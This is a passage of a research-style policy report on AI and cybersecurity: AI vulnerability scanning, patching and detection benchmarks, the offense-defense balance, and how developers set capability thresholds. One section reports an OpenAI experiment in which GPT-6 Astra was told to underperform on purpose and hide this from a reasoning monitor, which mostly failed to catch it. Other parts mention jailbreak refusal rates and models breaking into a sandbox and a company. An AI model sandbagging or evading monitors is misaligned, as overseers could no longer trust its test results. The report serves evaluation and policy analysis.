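Reviewers can disagree about whether a finding is valid. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it reported five flaws. According to Epoch AI, one was a low-severity vulnerability and four were false positives. Garrity counts three false positives and one ordinary bug with no effect on security. Both count only one vulnerability among the five, but curl is an unusually hard target because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it.

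Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched in October 2026, sends unreviewed findings to open-source projects that sign up. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version across 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine duplicates and one was invalid.

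The curl project's maintainers were much less impressed. According to VulnCheck, they decided that 19 of the scanner's 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. They had therefore confirmed 6 of the 25 reports they had assessed.

A report can describe a real mistake in the code that no attacker could use, and this probably explains much of the disagreement. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, wrote about a batch of 45 findings in which 41 identified problems, but ones so trivial that he thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if this continued. Even so, *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a change from AI "slop" to "high quality chaos" since about March 2026. Plausible reports need a skilled person's time, unlike useless ones, which are easy to throw away.

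Models also overstate how serious flaws are. Garrity compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. This matters because overloaded teams use severity to decide what to fix first.

Palo Alto Networks, a security company that used Mythos Preview on its own products, reported a false-positive rate of about 30 percent. In this kind of work, that rate is the share of reports that turn out to be wrong, so about 70 percent were valid, as in the invented funnel. The company still considered the exercise very worthwhile. Epoch AI reports that leading models did in under three weeks what the company regarded as a full year of penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission.

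Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides the clearest evidence of flaws being fixed. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview. An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla controls both the code and the release schedule, so it could itself take these flaws most of the way through the funnel. It had seen no bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. It was therefore the speed and volume of the work that impressed Mozilla.

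### Better models or bigger budgets?

At 21 notable organizations, the number of publicly recorded high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities was 142 percent above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. The rise coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI argues that it is confounded, because funding for finding vulnerabilities also increased. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI was paying for a similar effort.

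A 262 percent increase in the number of flaws found means 3.6 times as many. If spending on the search also rose 3.6-fold, the new model found no more flaws per dollar than the old ones.

There is some evidence that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Two months before Glasswing, Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). AISLE, a security startup, says that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview, but this is weaker evidence because recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Curl's experience also suggests that earlier models were good at finding flaws, because the earlier scanners had left Mythos Preview so little to find.

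The new model could be better at finding flaws even if the yield per dollar is constant, because searchers tend to find the easy flaws first. To find out, testers would have to run the old and new models on the same code with the same budget.

Existing benchmarks are poor at measuring how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar code. Anthropic cites CyberGym, on which models' scores rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. But Epoch AI notes that CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw and asks it to cause a crash, which is a different task from searching for the flaw. Epoch AI also considers the benchmark essentially saturated.

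Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage comes mainly from producing fewer false positives and ranking flaws better. The model can often write a working exploit, which proves that the flaw is real. Garrity's later figures show that Claude's severity ratings were still far from the maintainers', although they don't show whether older models did worse.

### Tests of automated patching

A correct fix removes the cause of a flaw without breaking anything else. Testers usually check a fix by repeating the original attack on the repaired program and then running the program's ordinary tests. A bad fix can pass both checks, for example by blocking the one input the testers used while leaving the faulty code open to others.

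The best-known public test is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help on open-source projects in which the organizers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. No single system did as well as these combined totals, and today's models are much stronger than the ones the teams used.

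BountyBench, a 2025 benchmark, separately tests how well AI systems find and fix 40 flaws that companies had paid rewards for. The best systems fixed 90 percent of the flaws when testers told them what was wrong, but the best score for finding flaws was 12.5 percent.

The open-source figures from 2026 show that fixing flaws was harder than finding them, the opposite of what these tests might have led people to expect. Fixes are delayed mostly by the work around them, such as deciding whether a report matters, checking that the change is safe and preparing a release. A benchmark that gives the model a confirmed flaw and grades the answer automatically doesn't measure that work.

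AI-written patches still need checking because they can introduce new security problems. The Hacker News gives examples from the companies 1Password and Veracode. A better way to test patching would be to ask maintainers whether they accepted each fix, how much they had to change it and whether anyone found a problem with it in the following months.

### The PHP emergency

Security researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to audit PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, and reported two critical flaws. PHP's makers released emergency fixes on October 21, 2026 (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026).

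Word had leaked early, so website operators had to assume that attackers with AI models were already looking for the flaws and that the fixes would give them further clues. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Limiting access protects a site before a fix is in place but shuts out some users, and the remediation funnel doesn't count this kind of measure.

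By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation by then. The break-ins showed that working exploits existed within five days of the fixes, but not that attackers had taken over ordinary websites. Fast patching, the restrictions on access, or difficulty using the exploits at scale may have prevented mass exploitation.

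The case also shows why the deadline in the funnel matters. Suppose 1,000 organizations run the affected software and a working exploit appears on the fifth day. If 900 have installed the fix by then, 100 are exposed. If only 300 have, 700 are exposed. Yet if all 1,000 install it by day 30, the score on a 30-day measure would be perfect either way. In an emergency, officials need to know how many systems are still exposed when the first working exploit appears.

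### Detecting intruders

Detection is harder to score than patching because a detector can fail either by missing an intruder or by raising so many false alarms that staff stop paying attention.

Suppose the hospital's network records a million events a day, and ten of them belong to an intrusion. A detector that flags 90 percent of the malicious events and only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones would raise about 9 real alerts and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. The claim that the detector "catches 90 percent of malicious activity" would be accurate but of little use to the person who has to read the alerts.

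Most AI tests of detection cover only part of this job. In Microsoft's CTI-REALM, the one defensive benchmark in Epoch AI's index, the model reads reports about attackers' methods and writes rules to detect those methods in computer logs. Its score, from 0 to 1, depends on how well the rules work. The test doesn't cover what happens after an alert, such as deciding whether to disconnect a machine that doctors are using.

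ExCyTIn-Bench, by Microsoft researchers, tests how well models investigate cyberattacks. Models search logs from eight simulated attacks to answer 589 questions about what happened. In the original 2025 tests, the best model scored 0.368 out of 1. That score is a useful baseline for measuring progress, but newer models have scored higher than those tested.

Controlled trials with working defenders are rare. Microsoft ran one on its assistant, Security Copilot, and published the results in 2024. Experienced security professionals with the assistant were 22 percent faster and 7 percent more accurate on prepared tasks than those without it. However, Microsoft was testing a product it sells, and the models were several generations older than today's. The participants also knew they were in an exercise, while defenders at work, such as a hospital's night shift, may go months without seeing a real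 intrusion.

Field evidence is mostly anecdotal. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from this case without knowing how many frauds the model missed and how many legitimate transfers it flagged.

Recovery has received even less attention. None of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index tests whether a model can help restore a damaged network, even though the speed of recovery largely determines how long a hospital must keep cancelling surgeries after a cyberattack.

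### Ranges with active defenders

RAND and AISI both want tests in which a security team tries to stop the attacking model. These tests would measure stealth as well as attack skill, and show whether AI helps defenders notice and remove an intruder.

Even slightly better defenders can change the outcome of a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like the one in AISI's The Last Ones range, and defenders have the same independent chance of noticing each step.

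| Chance of noticing each step | Chance that the whole attack goes unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 52% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 3% |

The same model would look dangerous against the weakest of these teams and almost harmless against the strongest. The example assumes that steps are independent and that noticing an intruder is enough to stop one, which isn't true in practice, but it shows why Sperisen and colleagues at RAND warn that results will depend on the defenders' skill. A success rate against "active defenders" means little unless the testers also report how skilled those defenders were.

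Using human analysts also makes the tests expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy, at a median of 15.4 hours each, come to roughly 185 hours. Three analysts watching throughout would work about 555 hours and, at an assumed $75 an hour, cost nearly $42,000, compared with about $2,000 for the model. The analysts would also know the network and the model's usual behavior after the first run, so testers would need a new team or a new network to keep later runs comparable.

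An automated defender is cheaper and behaves the same way each time, but an attacking model may learn to exploit its fixed responses. Evaluators can also record an attack and have different defenders examine the logs. This allows a fair comparison of how well they detect the attack, although a recorded attacker can't react when a defender blocks its route.

Testers could combine these methods by using an automated defender to track models over time and occasional exercises with human teams to check how realistic that defender is. To measure how much AI contributes, they could run an uplift trial on the defenders, comparing how often teams with and without a model stopped the same attacker, how long that took and how often they disrupted legitimate work.

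## The offense-defense balance: whom AI helps more

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. The question here is whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI once both have adapted to it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and considered how AI would affect each. It concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer. People also use "offense-defense balance" to refer to different outcomes, including what each side spends, how much damage attacks do and how much inconvenience security causes.

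### Why subtracting one score from the other doesn't work

Suppose a model scores 80 out of 100 on a test of attack and 70 on a test of defense. The 10-point difference is meaningless, because a point on the first test might represent a captured network and a point on the second a correct fix. If the next model scores 90 and 88, the difference shrinks to 2, but a hospital could be worse off, because a gang can use the extra attack skill the same day, while the extra fixes don't help until someone installs them.

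To compare the two sides, analysts need a common unit such as money. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, divide the defender's investment by the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen level of success. A higher ratio means an easier attack. With invented numbers, one new model can move this ratio in opposite directions for two defenders:

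| | Rural hospital | Large cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's spending | $1 million | $500 million |
| Attacker's cost for an even chance, old model | $50,000 | $50 million |
| Ratio | 20 | 10 |
| Attacker's cost for an even chance, new model | $25,000 | $100 million |
| Ratio | 40 | 5 |

If a hospital has nobody to run a new AI model, only its attackers benefit from it. A cloud company that uses the same model to repair its own software becomes harder to attack.

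Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call these two kinds of defender trailing-edge and leading-edge organizations. They argue that most theory about the balance assumes defenders will invest when the danger grows, but that many don't invest until after an attack. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor authentication.

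Real figures for a table like this one are hard to get. Lohn notes that published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of about a million.

### The argument that attackers gain first

The near-term argument starts from the labor that attacks require. The National Academies' experts think AI can readily compress reconnaissance, finding flaws and writing deceptive messages into fewer steps. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that a shortage of skilled people has, for over a decade, confined attackers to valuable targets or generic automated attacks.

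Suppose a tailored attack costs $20,000 in skilled labor and succeeds one time in 20. It is profitable only if a success brings in more than $400,000, so a small clinic is safe even with poor defenses. If AI cuts the cost to $200, a success only has to bring in more than $4,000. Murphy and Stone think many organizations have relied on not being worth an attacker's time, which was reasonable until now.

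But attackers face limits other than labor. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that fear of arrest deters some, and ransomware gangs still have to collect the ransom. Speed may also matter less than it seems. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) points out that many attack techniques are already fast and that intruders often move slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alerts. Defenders can also slow intruders by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting the rate of transfers or locking accounts.

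When AI speeds up one side more than the other, the effect can be large. Suppose an attack has to get past ten defenses and has a 50 percent chance of getting past each one before anyone notices. The chance that at least one of 100 such attacks succeeds is about 9 percent. If faster tools raise the attacker's chance at each defense to 60 percent, the chance of at least one success rises to about 45 percent. Without the faster tools, attackers would need roughly 620 attempts to reach 45 percent.

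A second premise is that defenders can't adopt AI as easily because they have to coordinate their work across teams and organizations. They must validate alerts, coordinate responses and install fixes without interrupting anything important. Withers (2025) adds in *Tipping the Scales* that attackers can tolerate unreliable tools better. A gang may lose one target if its agent crashes a server, but a hospital's agent may stop a surgery by disconnecting the wrong machine.

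Withers also expects defenders to struggle with computing costs. If a thorough search of one program costs $10,000, a hospital that runs 300 programs would need $3 million to search them all, while an attacker can search just one. But hospitals use much of the same software. If 3,000 of them shared the bill for those 300 programs, each would pay $1,000. Results can be shared too. Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* notes that what one defensive system discovers can quickly reach everyone who uses the affected software. Sharing is a good answer to the cost problem, although someone has to organize it and each hospital still has to install the fixes.

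The remaining premise is that fixes spread slowly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from the think tank IAPS, cites a survey of 150 organizations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15 percent installed patches at least monthly. It also cites data in which the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026.

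That fall probably exaggerates the change. The data cover only flaws for which an exploit exists. If the averages group flaws by year of disclosure, the recent figures are also too low, because a flaw disclosed in early 2026 could not yet have taken two years to exploit. Attackers also don't exploit most serious flaws. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a follow-up by Chauvin, who co-wrote the Epoch AI analysis, counts about 4,000 vulnerabilities rated critical in 2025, but only about 240 additions to the US government's catalog of exploited ones. Chauvin thinks attackers mostly lacked the time to exploit the rest. If that is right, AI will remove this protection by saving attackers time, but it won't if many of the flaws were of no use to them.

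### The exposure window

The third premise lends itself to a simple calculation. Once a fix is public, an organization is exposed from the day a working exploit exists until the day it installs the patch. If the patch comes first, the exposure is zero. With invented numbers, counted in days after the fix comes out:

| | Exploit ready | Patch installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, slow exploit | 20 | 30 | 10 |
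| Hospital, fast exploit | 1 | 30 | 29 |
| Hospital, fast exploit and faster patching | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Cloud company, slow exploit | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Cloud company, fast exploit | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The faster exploit leaves the hospital exposed for 19 more days and the cloud company for one more. To return to its earlier level of exposure, the hospital has to install patches in 11 days instead of 30. That is hard for an organization that can rarely take its imaging server offline, but it is a much smaller change than the attackers' 20-fold gain in speed.

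If AI halved both of the original times, to 10 days for the exploit and 15 for the hospital's patch, exposure would fall from 10 days to 5. Attackers gain only if AI saves them more days than it saves defenders. Once an exploit takes a single day, getting faster can add at most one more day of exposure, so the length of the window depends almost entirely on how quickly the hospital patches.

The calculation leaves out zero-days. If a gang discovers the flaw 60 days before the fix appears and has a working exploit from the start, a hospital that patches 30 days after the fix is exposed for 90 days. Faster patching would remove at most 30 of them. The software's maker has to find the flaw sooner to shorten the other 60.

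### The argument that defenders gain in the long run

A software maker can test its code before anyone else sees it. If it runs the best available model on every new version and fixes the flaws the model finds, attackers with the same model will have far fewer left to find. This is the most promising part of the argument that AI helps defenders more, because one fix before release protects every customer, including those who never install patches.

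Using AI to find flaws before release does little for software already in use, some of which has no maker left to fix it. Small makers may also be unable to afford the search. IAPS put the cost of running Mythos Preview at about five times that of Opus 4.6 and doubted that independent researchers would spend thousands of dollars to report flaws to projects that pay little or nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI to defend against attacks may also speed up offensive capabilities.

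Defenders can also know which machines they have, what those machines run and what normal activity looks like, while an intruder has to find this out without being noticed. The National Academies' experts envision continuous defense, in which AI keeps checking systems, repairing flaws and looking for intruders, using a single up-to-date picture of the network. They think attackers would find this advantage hard to copy because it grows with what defenders can observe.

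Many organizations don't have such a picture. Murphy and Stone cite research showing that a large group of companies don't use standard intrusion detection software, so a model would have little data to analyze. The National Academies' experts acknowledge that AI tools that can read a company's data and act on its systems also give attackers a new target.

The last premise is that any unchanging piece of software contains a finite number of flaws, so defenders could in principle remove them all. Murphy and Stone object that software rarely stays the same. New features introduce new flaws, and so do some repairs. Lohn expects AI to increase the number and complexity of the products defenders have to protect.

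Suppose a large system contains 1,000 flaws. Each year its makers remove half of the flaws and then add 100 new ones through updates. The number of flaws falls to 600 after one year and 400 after two, then levels off at 200. If programmers use AI to write much more code and add 200 flaws a year, the number levels off at 400 instead. In both cases the system ends up much safer than it was, but some flaws always remain for attackers to find.

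### What happens as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the balance changes if attackers and defenders both invest more. They compared defense to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good because the attacker can go around it, but a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful. They concluded that growing investment favors attackers at first, then favors defenders once they can cover nearly everything.

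A simplified version of their software case shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find the same share of them, independently. Defenders fix whatever they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they alone have found. If each side finds a share p, the expected number is

100 × p × (1 − p)

| Share each side finds | Flaws only attackers have found | Chance of at least one |
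|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives attackers more flaws to use. Once each side finds more than 50 percent of the flaws, defenders increasingly find the ones that attackers do. But an attacker may need only one flaw that defenders have missed, and will almost certainly have one until defenders have found nearly all of them. The number of flaws in a program can therefore fall substantially over several years before the program becomes hard to break into.

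Chauvin applies similar reasoning to AI. When people searched for vulnerabilities, attackers and defenders each examined small and mostly different parts of a huge amount of code, which Chauvin calls sparse sampling. Fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, didn't change this because setting it up for each program takes a lot of work. AI models need much less preparation, so defenders can examine nearly all of the code. Chauvin calls this dense sampling and expects it to favor defenders eventually.

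Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier methods, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. In the simplified model, if attackers and defenders each find 75 percent independently, attackers find about 19 flaws that defenders miss. If both use the same AI model and find exactly the same flaws, that number falls to zero. Chauvin thinks two searches with the same AI model would overlap heavily, which helps defenders. An attacker with a newer AI model, or one nobody has used on that code, would do better.

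The 70 to 80 percent is a personal estimate, and nobody knows the true number of flaws. Chauvin also expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult, because each published fix for existing software exposes the users who are slow to install it. Chauvin's optimism covers only finding flaws. In writing exploits, Chauvin expects AI to favor attackers, except where it helps defenders confirm and rank flaws. Chauvin also expects AI to favor attackers in breaking into live networks, which could remain a serious problem long after new zero-days become scarce.

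### Two expert positions and a survey

The National Academies' experts expect attackers to gain more from AI in the near term, but think defenders could benefit more later, given sustained investment and coordination. Withers, in a paper published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), judged in September 2025 that AI had so far helped defenders more, by letting them monitor and respond on a larger scale. The paper warned that rising computing costs, fully automated attacks and unreliable models could reverse this. It stresses that the outcome "is not predetermined" and depends partly on what governments and developers do. These are Withers's own views, since CNAS takes no institutional positions. The two accounts are compatible, because Withers wrote before the models of 2026 existed.

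The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed national security specialists between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the Future of National Security* that 57 percent expected AI to tilt the cyber balance toward attackers in the near term. Cybersecurity Dive reported this as 57 percent saying that AI was already helping attackers more, and gave the total number of respondents as 111. But only 42 people answered the optional section that included this question, so the 57 percent is about 24 people.

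Even if those 42 had been a random sample of US specialists, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 41 to 72 percent, so the true share could be less than half. The sample wasn't random, because the institute invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and specialists who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey also closed just before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so opinions may have changed since.

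The same group was optimistic about defense. When asked which defensive capabilities AI was very likely to improve within five years, 81 percent chose all of them. Defenders can improve in every respect and still fall behind if attackers improve faster. Like Murphy and Stone, respondents worried most in their written comments about poorly funded operators such as water systems and rural power companies.

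A survey like this can establish what experienced people believe and where they disagree, but not whether the balance has moved. Their beliefs are useful to know because many of them write threat assessments or advise on policy. But respondents read many of the same reports and news stories, so agreement among 24 of them is weaker evidence than 24 independent judgments would be. Their answers would be more useful as forecasts that someone could check later, such as the share of hospitals that, by the end of 2027, will install an urgent patch within 11 days.

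### Indicators that the balance is moving

Evidence of a shift has to come from measurements that officials repeat in the same way over several years. Each of these has at least one innocent explanation:

| Indicator | Change that would point toward attackers | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Days between a working exploit and an installed patch | Increases | Exploits exist that nobody uses |
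| New severe flaws per dollar in code that earlier models have searched | Stays level or rises | Testers have improved the harness |
| Share of exploited flaws that were zero-days when attackers first used them | Rises | Defenders have become better at noticing zero-day attacks |
| Additions to the catalog of exploited flaws, compared with new critical flaws | Rises above 2025's level of about 1 to 17 | Reviewers have changed how they rate severity |
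| Attacker's cost per success on a range with active defenders | Falls faster than the defenders' costs | The defenders were unusually weak |
| Tailored attacks on small organizations | Grow faster than those on large ones | Small organizations have begun to report more |
| Time to detect an intruder, compared with time to steal data | Detection falls further behind | Investigators have records only of the worst cases |

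The second indicator would test Chauvin's estimate. If Mythos Preview left only 20 to 30 percent of the severe flaws undiscovered, newer models should find far fewer in the same code than it did, and the number should keep falling as the software's makers fix them.

Several of the other measures depend on incident reports, which governments collect unevenly. IAPS has proposed a US Bureau of Cyber Statistics, or a similar office within CISA, to gather them. Whoever collects the reports should publish separate figures for large and small organizations, because better security at cloud companies could improve the average even as rural hospitals became easier to attack.

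## Capability thresholds: from a test result to a regulatory decision

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a rule or company policy requires action. It commits developers and officials to a response before they see the test result, so they don't have to improvise one when a new model is days from release.

A usable threshold has four parts. A health ministry that wanted one for attacks on hospitals might write:

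- **Ability:** The model can take over a fully patched hospital network without human help.
- **Evidence:** It succeeds in at least three of ten attempts on an agreed cyber range, with its safeguards off and a budget of 100 million tokens.
- **Burden of proof:** If the tests are inconclusive, the developer must treat the model as having the ability.
- **Response:** The developer may offer the model only to vetted defenders until outside testers have checked its safeguards.

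Most companies describe the ability that defines a threshold in a sentence or two and leave much of the rest to judgment, so two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### Showing an ability and ruling it out

A single working exploit against a real system shows that a model can write one. To rule the ability out, testers would need to see the model fail with every harness, budget and target that an attacker might plausibly use. For many models, testers have not demonstrated the ability but cannot rule it out. Whether a policy restricts these models depends on whether it requires proof of danger to restrict a model or proof of safety to allow it.

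The burden of proof can decide the outcome even when the test data don't change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a 60-question biology test on which OpenAI's threshold for concern is 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent but refused many questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because they may hide knowledge, and this raised the score to 90 percent.

Ruling out an ability is harder still if a model can deliberately underperform without being noticed. OpenAI told Astra to do worse on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's deliberate failures, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it underperforms on its own initiative. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did,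 which weakens any claim that a low score proves a model is safe.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two cyber levels. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a larger scale. It could do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

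1. Without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems."
2. Given only a broad goal, it can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. Without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the Critical level, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

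On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The strongest published evidence comes from the expert-led tests on a hardened browser and operating system. The experts supervised the model for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. The operating system attack succeeded within 12 hours.

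OpenAI released Astra on September 3 even though the model had crossed the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The framework allows release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That test covered only the model's own refusals, not the filters and monitoring that OpenAI adds for customers. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers.

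Later that month, OpenAI pulled the release of another model, GPT-6.1, after security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). On November 5, it launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

OpenAI defined the threshold, ran the most important tests, decided that Astra had crossed it and judged its own safeguards sufficient. An internal advisory group made a recommendation based on a safeguards report, but OpenAI has published only a summary of that report. Outsiders can therefore examine the threshold and many of the test results, but they can't fully check OpenAI's judgment that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

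### Did Astra meet the definition?

Astra's attacks on fully hardened targets failed in Irregular's tests, which is compatible with OpenAI's results because the tests differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access and let it run up to 64 subagents, additional agents that work on parts of the task. Irregular used other targets and gave Astra no public internet access. Astra also failed all seven of Irregular's Elite challenges, but seven failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 41 percent on challenges of that kind. Irregular's tests therefore did not show that Astra can breach fully hardened targets, but they do not rule it out.

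It is less clear that OpenAI's published evidence meets the company's own definition. The first condition requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, but the reported successes in the expert-led tests were against one browser and one operating system. The operating system attack also started from an ordinary user's account, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. The zero-days that Astra found in Irregular's tests don't supply the missing evidence, because Irregular classed none of those targets as fully hardened.

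The second condition doesn't require many systems. The browser attack was novel and started from a broad goal, but whether it was a complete cyberattack depends on whether the definition includes choosing a victim, moving through a network and avoiding detection. OpenAI's short explanation of its decision closely follows the first condition, not the second.

On a strict reading, then, OpenAI has shown that Astra can do this to some hardened systems and has not ruled out that it can do it to many. Treating Astra as Critical was still sensible, since a mistake would mainly have meant some unnecessary safeguards and delay. But OpenAI was applying the rule to itself. If a regulator had tried to impose the same classification, an unwilling developer could have cited Irregular's result and argued for months about what "many" and "fully hardened" mean.

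### How other companies draw the line

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest US developers, compared their thresholds as of January 2026 in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The wording below is condensed from that document.

| Company | What crosses the threshold | What testers would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits | How much enhancement is "significant" |
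| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | How much harm the model would add |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, without human guidance | How many systems, and how hardened |

Astra's browser attack would count differently under each company's definition. Anthropic's lists new exploit chains as an example, so the attack would be strong evidence by itself. Under OpenAI's, it would count as one of "many" systems, a number the definition doesn't specify. Under Google's, it would be only a starting point, because an exploit test doesn't measure marginal risk. Google's threshold is the closest to what governments care about, but also the hardest to test.

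Meta's threshold for zero-days also depends on how quickly defenders act. A model crosses it by finding and reliably exploiting critical flaws in popular software before defenders can find and patch them. A model that meets the threshold one year could therefore no longer meet it the next if software makers became faster at finding and patching flaws.

According to the Forum, most companies' thresholds are variations on two ideas: a model that enables unskilled people to carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out whole attacks by itself. The details are hard to define because security keeps changing, and today's advanced technique may be routine defensive practice in a few years. Companies have not agreed on what counts as "significant" uplift or as "best practice" security for a hardened target. Most also say little about how a model might help highly skilled attackers,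 such as foreign intelligence services, even though these may be able to do the most harm.

The Forum recommends basing decisions on several kinds of tests, since no single result is likely to be enough, but says nobody yet knows which combination would be. Tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag test and another benchmark it had used for the High level because both are saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the results to show further gains.

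Regulators could avoid some of these problems with a compute threshold, which applies to any model trained with more than a set number of calculations. Training computation is easy to measure, but a model trained with more of it isn't necessarily more dangerous. The Forum suggests using computation to decide which models to examine, then comparing each with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have changed materially.

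### The cost of being wrong

Any threshold will sometimes restrict a safe model or let a dangerous one through. The right burden of proof depends on how much harm each mistake does. We can illustrate the calculation in two steps with invented numbers.

The first step is to decide how likely danger has to be before restriction is worthwhile. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs nine times as much as restricting a safe one. If the probability that a model is dangerous is p, releasing it has an expected cost of 9p and restricting it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Restriction is cheaper when

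9p > 1 − p

which means when p is above 10 percent. An official who waits until danger is more likely than not is acting as if the two mistakes were equally costly.

The second step is to work out what a test result does to that probability. Suppose that 20 percent of new models are dangerous. The test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 20 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models:

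| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models (200) | 180 | 20 |
| Safe models (800) | 160 | 640 |
| Share that are dangerous | 53% | 3% |

After a positive result, the probability that the model is dangerous is about 53 percent, so the official should restrict it even though it is almost as likely to be safe. After a negative result, the probability is about 3 percent, so the official should release the model.

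The test is useful mainly because it gives the official grounds to release some models. Without it, the official would know only that each model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and would have to restrict them all, for a loss of 800 units, because releasing them all would lose 1,800. Following the test reduces the loss to 340 units, of which 160 come from restricting the safe models it flags and 180 from releasing the 20 dangerous ones it misses.

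These conclusions depend heavily on the inputs:

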